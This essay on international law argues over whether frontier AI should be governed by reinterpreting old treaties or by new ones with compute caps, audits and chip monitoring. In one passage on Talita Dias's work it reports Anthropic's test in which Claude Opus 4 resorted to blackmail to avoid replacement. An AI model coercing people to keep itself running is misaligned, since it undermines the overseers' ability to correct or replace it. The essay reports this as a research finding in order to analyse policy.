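# Governing frontier AI by reinterpreting existing treaties instead of writing new ones

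## How a treaty's meaning can change without amendment

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. To change its text, the parties must negotiate an amendment, which normally binds only the states that accept it. But a treaty's meaning can change while its text stays the same. A government may announce how it understands a clause. The parties may agree on a reading, or their officials may apply old rules to things the drafters never saw. A court may decide to read a nineteenth-century word in its present-day sense. International lawyers count all of this as interpretation and have rules for it.

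Those rules matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. One model can write software, answer chemistry questions and, once connected to the right tools, carry out long tasks with little supervision, so it does not fit neatly within the subject of any one treaty. Many of the treaties that might apply are also older than these models, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. A government that wants international rules for frontier AI can argue that existing treaties already cover some of what these models do, in which case the obligations are in force today. Alternatively, it can propose a new treaty written for the purpose and wait for other states to sign and ratify it.

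States have faced this choice before. *First report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (Nolte, 2013), written for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and codifies international law, quoted the worry that had started the project. The major law-making treaties of the years after 1945 are ageing, and as circumstances change they risk either becoming "frozen", and so less able to serve their purpose, or losing their connection to what the parties agreed. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) includes a blunter version from a New Zealand judge, in a case about a 1980 convention on child abduction. The judge wrote that revising the text was "simply impracticable" with so many states to persuade, so change had to come through interpretation.

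### The rules for reading a treaty

Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to interpret treaties. They also apply as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. On that basis, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, applied them to an 1858 treaty in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), a dispute involving Nicaragua, which was not a party to the Convention.

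An interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, starting with the ordinary meaning of its words in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context is the rest of the treaty, together with any agreements or instruments that the parties made in connection with concluding it. The purpose gives limited guidance because most treaties have several, some of them in conflict, as the World Trade Organization's appeal judges remarked in a passage that the International Law Commission quotes.

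Article 31(3) also requires the interpreter to take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how it applies, and any later practice in applying it that establishes their agreement on its meaning. The interpreter must also consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties, so a trade agreement, for example, is not read in isolation from an environmental convention that binds the same states. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning prevails over the ordinary one.

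Article 32 covers supplementary material, including the treaty's preparatory work (drafts and negotiating records) and the circumstances in which states concluded it. An interpreter may always use this material to confirm a reading, but may use it to determine the meaning only when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

No element of interpretation automatically outranks the others. The Commission describes interpretation as "a single combined operation", and in 1966 it compared this to throwing all the elements into a crucible. So nobody can win an argument about how an old treaty applies to a new technology by citing only the treaty's purpose or only a recent joint statement.

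### Four ways to move a reading

The easiest tool to use is the interpretive declaration, which one state can make on its own. The Commission's 2011 *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* defines it as a unilateral statement by which a state or an international organisation purports to specify or clarify the meaning or scope of a treaty. With a reservation, by contrast, a state tries to exclude or alter the legal effect of a provision as it applies to that state. Under the Guide, a statement's label does not determine which of the two it is. A "declaration" that would in substance release its author from a duty is a reservation and has to meet the conditions for one. Other parties can approve, oppose or ignore a declaration, and the Guide does not treat silence alone as approval. A declaration does not by itself change anyone's obligations, but an interpreter may weigh it along with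 other evidence. If every party approves it, it can amount to an agreement on the treaty's interpretation.

A single state's statement therefore carries little weight against the others. The tribunal in Philip Morris's investment claim against Uruguay thought it would be "quite novel" to give such a statement substantial weight, let alone decisive weight. An older example comes from the 1864 Geneva Convention, which required ambulances to fly a red cross on a white ground. During the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, the Ottoman Empire announced that its own ambulances would use a red crescent because the cross offended Muslim soldiers. After an exchange of letters, the other parties accepted this, but only for the duration of that war. Conferences in 1899, 1906 and 1907 declined to add the crescent to the text, although in 1906 the other states accepted Ottoman and Persian reservations on the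 point. The crescent entered the treaty in 1929. The International Law Commission regards the earlier tolerance as a temporary exception that neither reinterpreted the 1864 text nor changed the obligation.

A subsequent agreement requires a deliberate common act by all the parties, intended to clarify the treaty's meaning or how it applies. It can take any form, including an exchange of letters, a memorandum that is not legally binding, or a decision of a conference of the parties. The Commission calls such an agreement an "authentic" means of interpretation because it is evidence of how the parties themselves understand the treaty. Interpreters must take it into account, but it is not automatically conclusive, and it carries more weight the clearer and more specific it is. Parties can provide in advance for binding interpretations, as Canada, Mexico and the United States did in the North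 American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which made interpretations by its intergovernmental commission binding on investment tribunals.

An agreement among some but not all of the parties is only a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32. If thirty governments at a summit declared that a treaty with 180 parties covers frontier models, their declaration would be some useful evidence of the treaty's meaning but not an authentic interpretation.

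Subsequent practice is agreement that an interpreter infers from the parties' conduct. That conduct can include legislation, court judgments, official statements, and silence when the circumstances call for a reaction. All parties must share the understanding, but they need not all act on it. Once established, a subsequent practice has the same rank as a subsequent agreement, and its weight depends partly on whether and how the parties repeat it. The two can be hard to distinguish. In one NAFTA arbitration, the United States argued that separate acts by the three governments amounted to a subsequent agreement. The tribunal found too little evidence of an agreement but held that the same evidence established a subsequent practice.

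How close to unanimous the parties' practice must be to affect a treaty's meaning depends partly on who is judging. In a 2006 WTO dispute over how the United States calculated anti-dumping duties, the European Communities pointed to 76 members that had adopted a different method. The panel answered that this would show only that a considerable number of members took a different approach. The European Court of Human Rights has been less strict. In *Loizidou v. Turkey*, it found "practically universal agreement" among the parties to the European Convention on Human Rights while acknowledging that two states might be exceptions.

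The way states apply a treaty can widen or narrow its meaning. The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation does not appear, on its ordinary meaning, to require charter flights to obtain permission before landing en route, but states have long demanded it and the requirement is now generally accepted. In 1996 the ICJ relied on practice to read a text narrowly. It held that old bans on "poison or poisonous weapons" did not cover nuclear weapons, since states had always understood the words to mean weapons whose prime or even exclusive effect is to poison or asphyxiate. The words could perhaps have covered nuclear weapons, but the parties' conduct supported the narrower reading, and an attempt to bring frontier AI under an existing ban could fail for the same reason.

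In an evolutive reading, an interpreter, usually a court, gives a treaty term its present meaning. The parties need not agree on that meaning today, because the court presumes that they intended the term to be capable of change when they concluded the treaty. The judgment binds the states in the case and may persuade others. The International Law Commission did not favour either evolutive or fixed readings in general. It observed that most courts reach an evolutive reading through the ordinary rules of interpretation rather than a separate method, and it advised some caution. It also concluded that later agreements and practice may help to show whether the parties meant a term to evolve.

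### "Comercio" and sound recordings

An 1858 treaty placed part of the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua on the Costa Rican bank of the San Juan River, so the water there is Nicaraguan. It also gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation along some 140 kilometres of the river "con objetos de comercio". In the mid-1990s Nicaragua began charging fees for passengers on Costa Rican boats and making the boats stop at army posts. Costa Rica took the dispute to the ICJ in 2005.

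The case depended on the meaning of two words, which the Court interpreted in different ways. *Objetos* can mean articles or purposes. Nicaragua argued for "articles", which would have limited the right to carrying goods. The ICJ chose "purposes", without relying on any change in the word's meaning over time. Reading *objetos* as "articles" made the rest of the sentence meaningless, and another provision of the treaty used the word in the abstract sense. An unratified treaty of 1857 had used a plainer phrase, "artículos de comercio", when the two states meant goods. In 1887 both governments had also given an arbitrator English translations that read "for the purposes of commerce".

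The remaining question was what *comercio* meant. Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods, that it came to include services much later, and that there were no tourists on the river when the treaty was written. It said fidelity to the drafters therefore required the old meaning. Costa Rica argued for a very wide meaning, relying on a nineteenth-century dictionary entry that included dealings between peoples. On that reading, boats carrying public officials to riverside villages would also qualify.

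The Court rejected both. It accepted that interpretation seeks the parties' common intention at the time of the treaty, and it listed cases in which it had kept to a term's original meaning for that reason. But the parties may have intended a term's meaning to change over time. The Court presumes this, as a general rule, where they used a generic term, knowing that its meaning was likely to evolve, and concluded the treaty for a very long period or for "continuing duration". It took this reasoning from its 1978 judgment on the phrase "territorial status" in a dispute between Greece and Turkey. *Comercio* was generic because it named a class of activity, and the 1858 settlement was perpetual, so the present meaning governed. Carrying passengers, including tourists, was commerce if they or someone on their behalf paid more than a token price. Free transport was not commerce, and neither was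 the use of government boats for non-commercial public service.

The Court's reasoning was more controversial than its result. *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reported Marko Milanovic's criticism that the Court was confused about what interpretation is. In a separate opinion, Judge Skotnikov disagreed with the majority's reasoning but reached the same result through subsequent practice. Costa Rican operators had carried tourists on the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had consistently allowed it without protest. This approach avoids the question of what the drafters must have foreseen in 1858, but it needs ten years of toleration, which a government worried about a technology only a few years old will not have.

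The WTO dispute *China – Publications* was decided in the same year. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it made commitments under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which each member records in a schedule. China's schedule included the entry "Sound recording distribution services". *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) describes the dispute as being over whether that entry covered delivering music to consumers electronically or only on a physical medium such as a CD. The United States argued that it covered both. China, whose rules barred foreign-invested firms from distributing music electronically, argued that it covered only physical media.

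The WTO Appellate Body, the organisation's appeal tribunal, sided with the United States. It held that "sound recording" and "distribution" are generic enough that what they apply to may change over time, and that WTO agreements and schedules create continuing obligations for an indefinite period. It cited the *comercio* judgment, issued only months earlier. It also reasoned that if the terms in each schedule kept the meaning they had when it was concluded, two members with identical entries could have different obligations just because they had joined in different years. China argued that GATS aims at "progressive liberalization" through successive negotiations, and that a present-day reading would give away more than China had conceded. The tribunal replied that this principle governs what members promise in future rounds and does not justify narrowing commitments they have already made.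 China's last argument was that a treaty whose meaning is in doubt should be read in the way least burdensome to the state that owes the duty, but the tribunal found that the meaning was not in doubt.

*China – Publications* is weaker authority for evolutive reading than its frequent pairing with the *comercio* case suggests. The Appellate Body was not persuaded that the 2001 meaning would have led to a different result, and the panel had found that selling music online was already technically possible and a commercial reality before China's commitments took effect. The Appellate Body therefore did not have to apply a word to a technology unknown to the parties. The ICJ also wrote of a term's meaning evolving, whereas the Appellate Body wrote of a change in what the term applies to. The second idea is a smaller step for a judge, because "distribution" can keep its meaning and still cover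 a new way of distributing.

Under the test applied in both decisions, a term's meaning can evolve if the term is generic and the treaty has a long or indefinite duration. Terms that refer to one specific thing chosen by the parties fail this test. The ICJ kept the original meaning of "centre of the main channel" in an 1890 boundary agreement, and other judgments that look to the time of conclusion concern watersheds, place names and the mouth of a river. However, in the 2005 *Iron Rhine* arbitration between Belgium and the Netherlands, the tribunal let rather technical railway rules evolve although no generic term was at issue, because the line had to remain workable as railway engineering changed. For frontier AI, the test is encouraging where a treaty of unlimited duration refers to a broad class of things or activities, but much less so where the drafters wrote a closed list.

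### Where interpretation stops

All four tools work on an existing text, and it is hard to tell when using them amends the treaty instead of interpreting it. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement in whatever form they choose, so the same document could be an interpretation or an amendment. The International Law Commission presumes that parties who agree on something or follow a practice in applying their treaty intend to interpret it, not to amend or modify it.

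The presumption goes back to a dispute among states in 1968. The Commission had proposed a draft Article 38, under which later practice could modify a treaty if it established the parties' agreement to do so. The conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention deleted the article by 53 votes to 15, with 26 abstentions. Many scholars think the vote left the question to customary law, which in their view allows modification by practice. Courts have mostly declined to say that practice can modify a treaty, and the Commission concluded in 2018 that the possibility "has not been generally recognized". It reasoned that states should not get round the amendment procedure they wrote into a treaty, that informal change causes problems for national constitutions, and that treaties become less stable if practice can alter them.

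The presumption leads judges to accept some very broad readings, because they would rather not announce that states have modified a treaty informally. The Commission acknowledges that an agreed interpretation may go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words. The standard example is Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, and the ICJ accepted this in 1971 without calling it an amendment.

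The European Court of Human Rights has gone furthest in accepting that state practice can amend a treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly permitted the death penalty. In 2010 the Court found that all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing it in all circumstances, that all but three of the signatories had ratified the protocol, and that states were consistently observing a moratorium. The Court held that these facts were "strongly indicative" that the parties had amended the Convention to remove this exception. Even this change took near-unanimity and a new written protocol.

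WTO judges have less freedom to reinterpret treaties. Their governing rules forbid them to add to or diminish members' rights and obligations, and the Appellate Body has refused to treat an agreement on how to apply a provision as a means of creating new obligations. Even in the cases where a term's meaning evolved, the courts kept to the treaty's wording. The ICJ accepted that the meaning of *comercio* could change over time, but it rejected Costa Rica's widest reading because that would have covered virtually all navigation on the river and left the phrase "for the purposes of commerce" without any limiting effect.

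Interpretation can make a general duty more demanding. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that what a state must do to "ensure" that its contractors follow the rules "may change over time". If the parties to an existing treaty agreed that it covers frontier models, its duties to refrain or to prevent would apply to those models, and the standard for adequate prevention could rise as knowledge improved. But interpretation cannot set the amount of computing power above which a developer needs a licence, oblige companies to report training runs to an agency the treaty never created, or give inspectors the right to enter a data centre. The parties could all write such rules into a document and call it an interpretation, and while they all agreed, it would be presumed to be an interpretation rather than an amendment. A state that had not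 agreed could object that it never consented to the new rules, and it would have the stronger argument.

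## The case for interpreting existing law first

Lawyers who want to begin with existing law rarely reject new treaties on AI. They argue that governments should first find out what their present obligations require and apply them, then negotiate about whatever is missing. Talita Dias and Rashmin Sagoo made this case in *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, an essay published in January 2024 by Just Security, an online law and security journal. Sagoo directs the international law programme at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, where Dias was a senior research fellow. They write that respect for international law "should be the starting point" of AI governance, because it gives states, companies and campaigners a common language that already works.

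### Rules about conduct

Most international rules govern conduct, whatever tools are used. For example, one state may not use coercion to interfere in another's internal affairs, whether with bribes, radio broadcasts or AI. Dias and Sagoo call international law "technology neutral" for this reason. They rely on the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and the ban on the use of force apply to weapons of every kind. Without concluding that AI is a weapon, they argue that because the law applies to behaviour, most old rules can cover a new technology through what they call "evolutionary interpretation".

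Dias and Sagoo's *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), an article in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, opens with the question of whether states should use international law to govern AI at all. They argue that this choice is no longer fully open, because a state keeps its treaty and customary duties when it starts using AI. The remaining questions are how those duties apply and whether they are enough.

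Dias and Sagoo briefly concede that some rules concern particular goods or technologies, such as radio broadcasting. In the 1996 opinion, the general duties carried over to nuclear weapons, but the old bans on poison did not. Neutrality is therefore a good argument for applying rules that demand care or restraint in general terms, but a much weaker one for applying bans, thresholds and inspection duties, which are the rules that people worried about frontier AI usually ask for.

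Dias developed the argument in more detail in *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an October 2025 essay for Just Security. She wrote it after moving to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. The essay covers AI agents that act through other software, for instance by making purchases or by writing and running code. Such an agent often needs access to a person's files, emails and calendar, and it may leak what it finds there. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to respect privacy and to protect people from interference with it by others. The duty to protect people means that states have to control what companies do, even though the treaty does not bind companies. Dias applies this duty to the design and development of agents as well as their use.

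She also reads existing law as forbidding states from using agents to cause physical harm abroad or disrupt another country's democratic processes. In her view, it also protects agents that a government or company runs for public functions such as health care and transport. She adds that it "arguably" obliges states to take care over the agents that others develop and deploy on their territory, though lawyers dispute how far this duty extends.

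This kind of reading becomes strained in one of Dias's examples. She cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement in a test with a fictional company, and connects such behaviour to the right of individuals to form and express opinions freely. Blackmail may well interfere with that right. But the test was alarming because a model acted against the people in charge of it to stay in operation, and a right to hold opinions does not address that. A lawyer can often find an existing rule that covers part of an AI risk but not the part that most worries safety researchers.

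### Slow treaties and weaker texts

Dias and Sagoo write that new treaties take time and political will and "may be easily outpaced by the development of technology". States must agree on a forum and a text, and enough of them must ratify the treaty for it to enter into force. In that time developers release new models, and a definition that fits one generation of systems may not cover the next. Interpretation avoids the wait for ratification, and officials can apply existing obligations to whatever models are on the market.

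*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a related argument. It proposes that developers report critical AI safety incidents within about 72 hours, in line with protocols in aviation, nuclear power and public health, and notes that those industries "didn't wait for international treaties". On this account, states begin with narrow steps and build the larger structure later. This supports starting small, but it is a weaker reason to start with interpretation, because a 72-hour reporting window would be a new rule.

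Governments that agree with one another can make a treaty in months. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force in October. Governments that disagree about a new treaty will also struggle to agree on how to interpret an existing one. Interpretation is most clearly faster when one state can declare a reading alone or a court can adopt one in a pending case, but those readings bind the fewest states.

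Dias and Sagoo also worry that states negotiating a new treaty might accept standards "watered down for AI" to reach consensus. Human rights treaties already protect privacy, for example, and negotiating a clause on AI and privacy would give governments that dislike this protection a chance to weaken it. If the new clause were narrower, they could argue that it governs AI because it is more recent and more specific. If the negotiation failed, a government could cite the rejected proposal as evidence that existing law did not cover the matter.

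The danger is plausible, but the essay gives no example of it, and drafters can limit it. Article 10 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, provides that nothing in the part defining the crimes limits existing or developing international law for purposes other than the statute. An AI treaty could contain a similar clause, though states would have to agree to it too.

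Finally, the argument holds that states should learn what the law already requires before they decide what is missing. Dias and Sagoo list questions states should answer before choosing a treaty: whether the present framework leaves particular values or vulnerable groups unprotected, whether it needs more detail, and whether a suitable forum for global talks already exists. This is sensible advice for negotiators, who might otherwise spend years seeking a commitment that other states have already made. But the study has no natural end, because new models raise new questions and a government that wants to avoid a treaty can always ask for more analysis.

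### The Oxford Process

Dias and Sagoo take their precedent from cyber operations, where lawyers and governments have spent years working out how old rules apply. Much of the lawyers' work came from the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace, which Dias helped to found. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale law professor who was legal adviser to the US State Department from 2009 to 2013, also took part. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, Koh said that several groups developing norms for cyberspace had all stalled, and that the founders responded, "Why don't we just do this in a grassroots way?" They began during the COVID-19 pandemic and issued several statements, each signed by more than a hundred specialists.

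The group holds a workshop, drafts a statement and then collects signatures. Its third workshop, in October 2020, brought together more than 70 lawyers, diplomats, industry representatives and computer scientists. The resulting statement, which Just Security published, covers foreign cyber operations that harm elections. It was meant to provide "a short list of consensus protections" that already applied to balloting, the verification of votes and the information voters receive, rather than to restate all the relevant law. Other statements cover health care and infrastructure.

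Koh thinks that this influences governments. He said that when they encounter legal norms that others have firmly declared, "they tend to accept them", and he noted that the United Nations has quoted the group's work. Under the Vienna Convention, though, a statement by scholars is neither a subsequent agreement nor subsequent practice, because the scholars who signed it are not parties to the treaties. The ICJ's Statute still lets it consult the writings of leading scholars as a subsidiary means of determining the law. A statement gains more force when governments repeat it as their own view, and a quotation in a UN document is only a modest sign that they have.

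The group also plans to take up AI, according to the report of Koh's talk. The method would probably transfer best to AI-enabled attacks on hospitals or elections, where the victims and the prohibited act are much the same as before. A short list that everyone can sign would be harder to write for frontier AI development, because it would have to specify what governments should demand of their own companies before any harm occurs. Funding could also become a problem. The Oxford Process (2022) disclosed in its compendium that Microsoft and the Japanese government helped fund the work behind the statements, and noted that the views in it are not necessarily the sponsors'. Microsoft now develops AI models, so it would have a direct stake in what a statement on AI development required.

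Koh sees a place for new agreements alongside interpretation. In the same talk he suggested that states might conclude a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, modeled on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The treaty would need a "last clear chance" principle, under which whoever gives final approval for an action could be held accountable for the result. His tone had become urgent by September 2026, when he and Beatrice Walton presented technology leaders' warnings about AI as a demand for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it (Koh and Walton 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*).

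### Two meanings of "existing law applies"

Hardly any government disputes that existing international law applies to AI, at least in war. *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, the US military academy's law-of-war centre, describes this as the prevailing consensus among states. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy note from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, reports that the idea "has not encountered significant opposition". Governments can agree on this partly because it doesn't commit them to a particular interpretation of the law.

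Some people use existing law to argue for more duties. Rights groups and individuals who signed Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* invoke humanitarian and human rights law in calling on states and technology companies to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In Anthropic's US lawsuit against the Department of War, other organisations filed Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights and Tech Organizations Amicus Brief* (2026), an outside submission that cites the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and the 1949 Geneva Convention on civilians. Some governments lean the same way. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, wants to base AI governance on human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from the opening of the UN's new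 forum on AI.

Other governments argue that existing law is enough in order to resist new duties. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that no new treaty is necessary. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* recounts that Russia and India were among five countries that voted in late 2023 against a nonbinding resolution on the subject. Yet in the UN talks on cyber operations, Russia has pressed for a new convention on information security, while the United States and its allies have answered that existing law applies. Russia's view of whether existing law suffices has changed with the subject, which suggests that strategic interest explains much of its position.

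Some positions fall in between. Nabil, who works at a Washington think tank, opposes a single global AI agency and wants existing UN bodies to handle AI in their own fields, mostly through voluntary frameworks. That would not necessarily read more duties into old treaties. According to Nabil, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, has supported a new agency. Gill also said in October 2026 that states can already rely on existing norms and humanitarian law for AI, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *The UN Can Rely on Humanitarian Law to Regulate AI* (2026, in Russian). His two positions are compatible if existing law is a minimum that states can add to.

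One can find out which meaning a speaker intends by asking what existing law requires that states or companies are not doing now. The joint statement on warfare gives an answer. A government that has no answer is defending present practice. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament that humanitarian law limits weapons nobody has yet created, but that there may still be questions about how to interpret it and whether states comply.

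Governments can also use interpretation to loosen their duties. *As norms and rules falter*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, reports law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell's warning that flexible readings give leaders more leeway to use force. She was not writing about AI, but the same risk applies, because if lawyers treat a text as open to adaptation, a government can propose a reading that suits its own programme.

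### What the position has to prove

Supporters of interpreting existing law first have to show that existing texts cover the risks of frontier AI, that states will accept the new readings, and that this will happen sooner than states could agree on a new treaty. Dias herself supplies much of the evidence against the first claim. Her 2025 essay acknowledges that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually bear responsibility for foreseeable harms, while an agent's behaviour may not be foreseeable. Companies' human rights commitments are voluntary at the international level. Enforcement depends on domestic legal systems, because there is no central mechanism and divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council. The review of existing law that she and Sagoo asked for in 2024 has therefore already found gaps, and several of them concern private companies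 building powerful models.

Acceptance and speed are easier to judge from the record on cyber operations. Russia put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. In 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. In 2017 a later group broke up without a report because its members could not agree on how self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law applied. Since then a growing number of governments have published national positions, and in 2024 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, produced a guide to help others write theirs (cited in UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security*, 2026). Dias and Sagoo consider all this significant progress. In 2026, however, campaigners at Access Now were still asking states to turn their consensus into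 a shared understanding (*Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security*).

Governments took fifteen years to agree that international law applied to cyber operations, and thirteen years later they still have not settled how it applies. AI starts from a better position, because few states dispute that the law applies to it and the work on cyber operations covers some of the same conduct. But states still have to agree on how the law applies, which is the slower part. For frontier AI, they would also have to agree on how far a government must control the companies that build the models.

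## The case for new treaties, alone or after interpretation

No treaty in force limits the computing power a company may use to train a model, sets a capability level at which development must stop, or provides for counting the world's AI chips or inspecting data centres. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does none of this either. Villalobos and Maas observe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that its duties mostly repeat established rules, and that it makes exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment. Two of these exceptions are relevant to training frontier models, which is usually done by private companies before deployment.

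Supporters of new treaties argue that interpretation cannot close these gaps, including the lack of an agreed limit on computing power. Developers measure computing power in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and regulators do too because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found regulatory thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A general duty to prevent harm gives a judge no reason to choose one of these thresholds over another.

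Treaty drafters often use numerical limits to avoid disputes over what words mean. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap made clear which tests were too large, but left plenty of room for disagreement about how to measure a test's size.

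An AI threshold would also have to change over time. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. A new treaty could create an office to adjust the cap, which interpretation could not do. In their draft, a director-general could change the threshold at once if delay posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it.

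### A ban on frontier training

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. They wrote their proposal as a full set of treaty articles with commentary. Each party would agree not to develop artificial superintelligence or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

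Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the limits would be based on computing power. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the cap would stop frontier development. The parties would also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because these would let developers get round the cap.

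Verification depends on monitoring chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to locate every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it under monitoring in a declared facility. Inspectors would continuously check what those chips were doing and track new chips from the factory onwards. A state could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, the founding members of the agreement's executive council, so either could veto a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection of this kind goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers' intelligence agencies to partly compensate for this veto.

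The agreement would have no end date. A state could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. If it then worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could take "Protective Actions" against it, including military attacks on AI hardware.

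### A pause that depends on audits

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by recommending a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let frontier development continue under supervision. Two of the three researchers work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. Under the treaty, a model that crosses a computing threshold would be subject to audits, and if the auditors found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold.

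The institutes would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power those customers use. To check that other states were complying, governments would examine customs and financial records, look for data centres by satellite and by their electricity use, and conduct inspections.

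The proposal depends on a judgment that auditors cannot yet make with confidence. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They would therefore require the developer to convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable. How often the treaty led to a pause would depend on how much doubt the institutes tolerated, and this might differ greatly between rival countries.

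Scholefield and colleagues include no exit clause in their recommendations. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state could withdraw from a treaty without one only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right.

### How a limit would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July, addresses the problem of states leaving an agreement. Finke assumes a cap on training like the one Scher and colleagues propose, signed by the NATO states and China. Finke relies on other people's work for verification and pessimistically assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips. They would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

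Finke examined eight earlier arrangements, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none states the conditions under which its purpose would be met and it could end. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state that wanted to end the cap might therefore only have to refuse to agree on conditions until the term ran out.

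A party could also withdraw early on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, the signatories would have time to respond. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. This exit is much easier than the one Scher and colleagues offer, and a departing state would keep its chips. But Finke expects that governments that see no plausible way out would hesitate to sign or would break the agreement later.

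### What a reading could supply

The table shows which parts of the three proposals states might reach by reading a treaty they already have.

| Provision | Proposed by | Could a reading supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or cap measured in computing power | Scher and colleagues; Scholefield and colleagues; Finke | No. |
| Audits of large models and their developers | Scholefield and colleagues | In part. A duty to prevent serious harm could require states to demand audits, but would not settle who performs them or when. |
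| Reports by cloud companies on their customers | Scholefield and colleagues | In part, on the same basis. States can also require these reports under their own laws. |
| Pause after a finding of unacceptable risk | Scholefield and colleagues | In part. A state might have to stop a danger it knew about, but a foreign institute's finding would not bind it. |
| Chip registers and monitoring of data centres | Scher and colleagues | No. |
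| Inspection of suspicious sites | Scher and colleagues; Scholefield and colleagues | Only for another treaty's purposes. |
| Asylum for whistleblowers | Scher and colleagues | Possibly, under the 1951 Refugee Convention. |
| Military action against forbidden projects | Scher and colleagues | Doubtful. |
| End date, notice period and conditions for lifting limits | Scher and colleagues; Finke | No. The old treaty's exit terms would apply. |

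Existing inspection powers cover only the subject of the treaty that grants them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another party's territory, which could include a data centre. But the sole purpose must be to resolve doubts about compliance with that convention, so a party could not request an inspection over concerns about a large training run alone.

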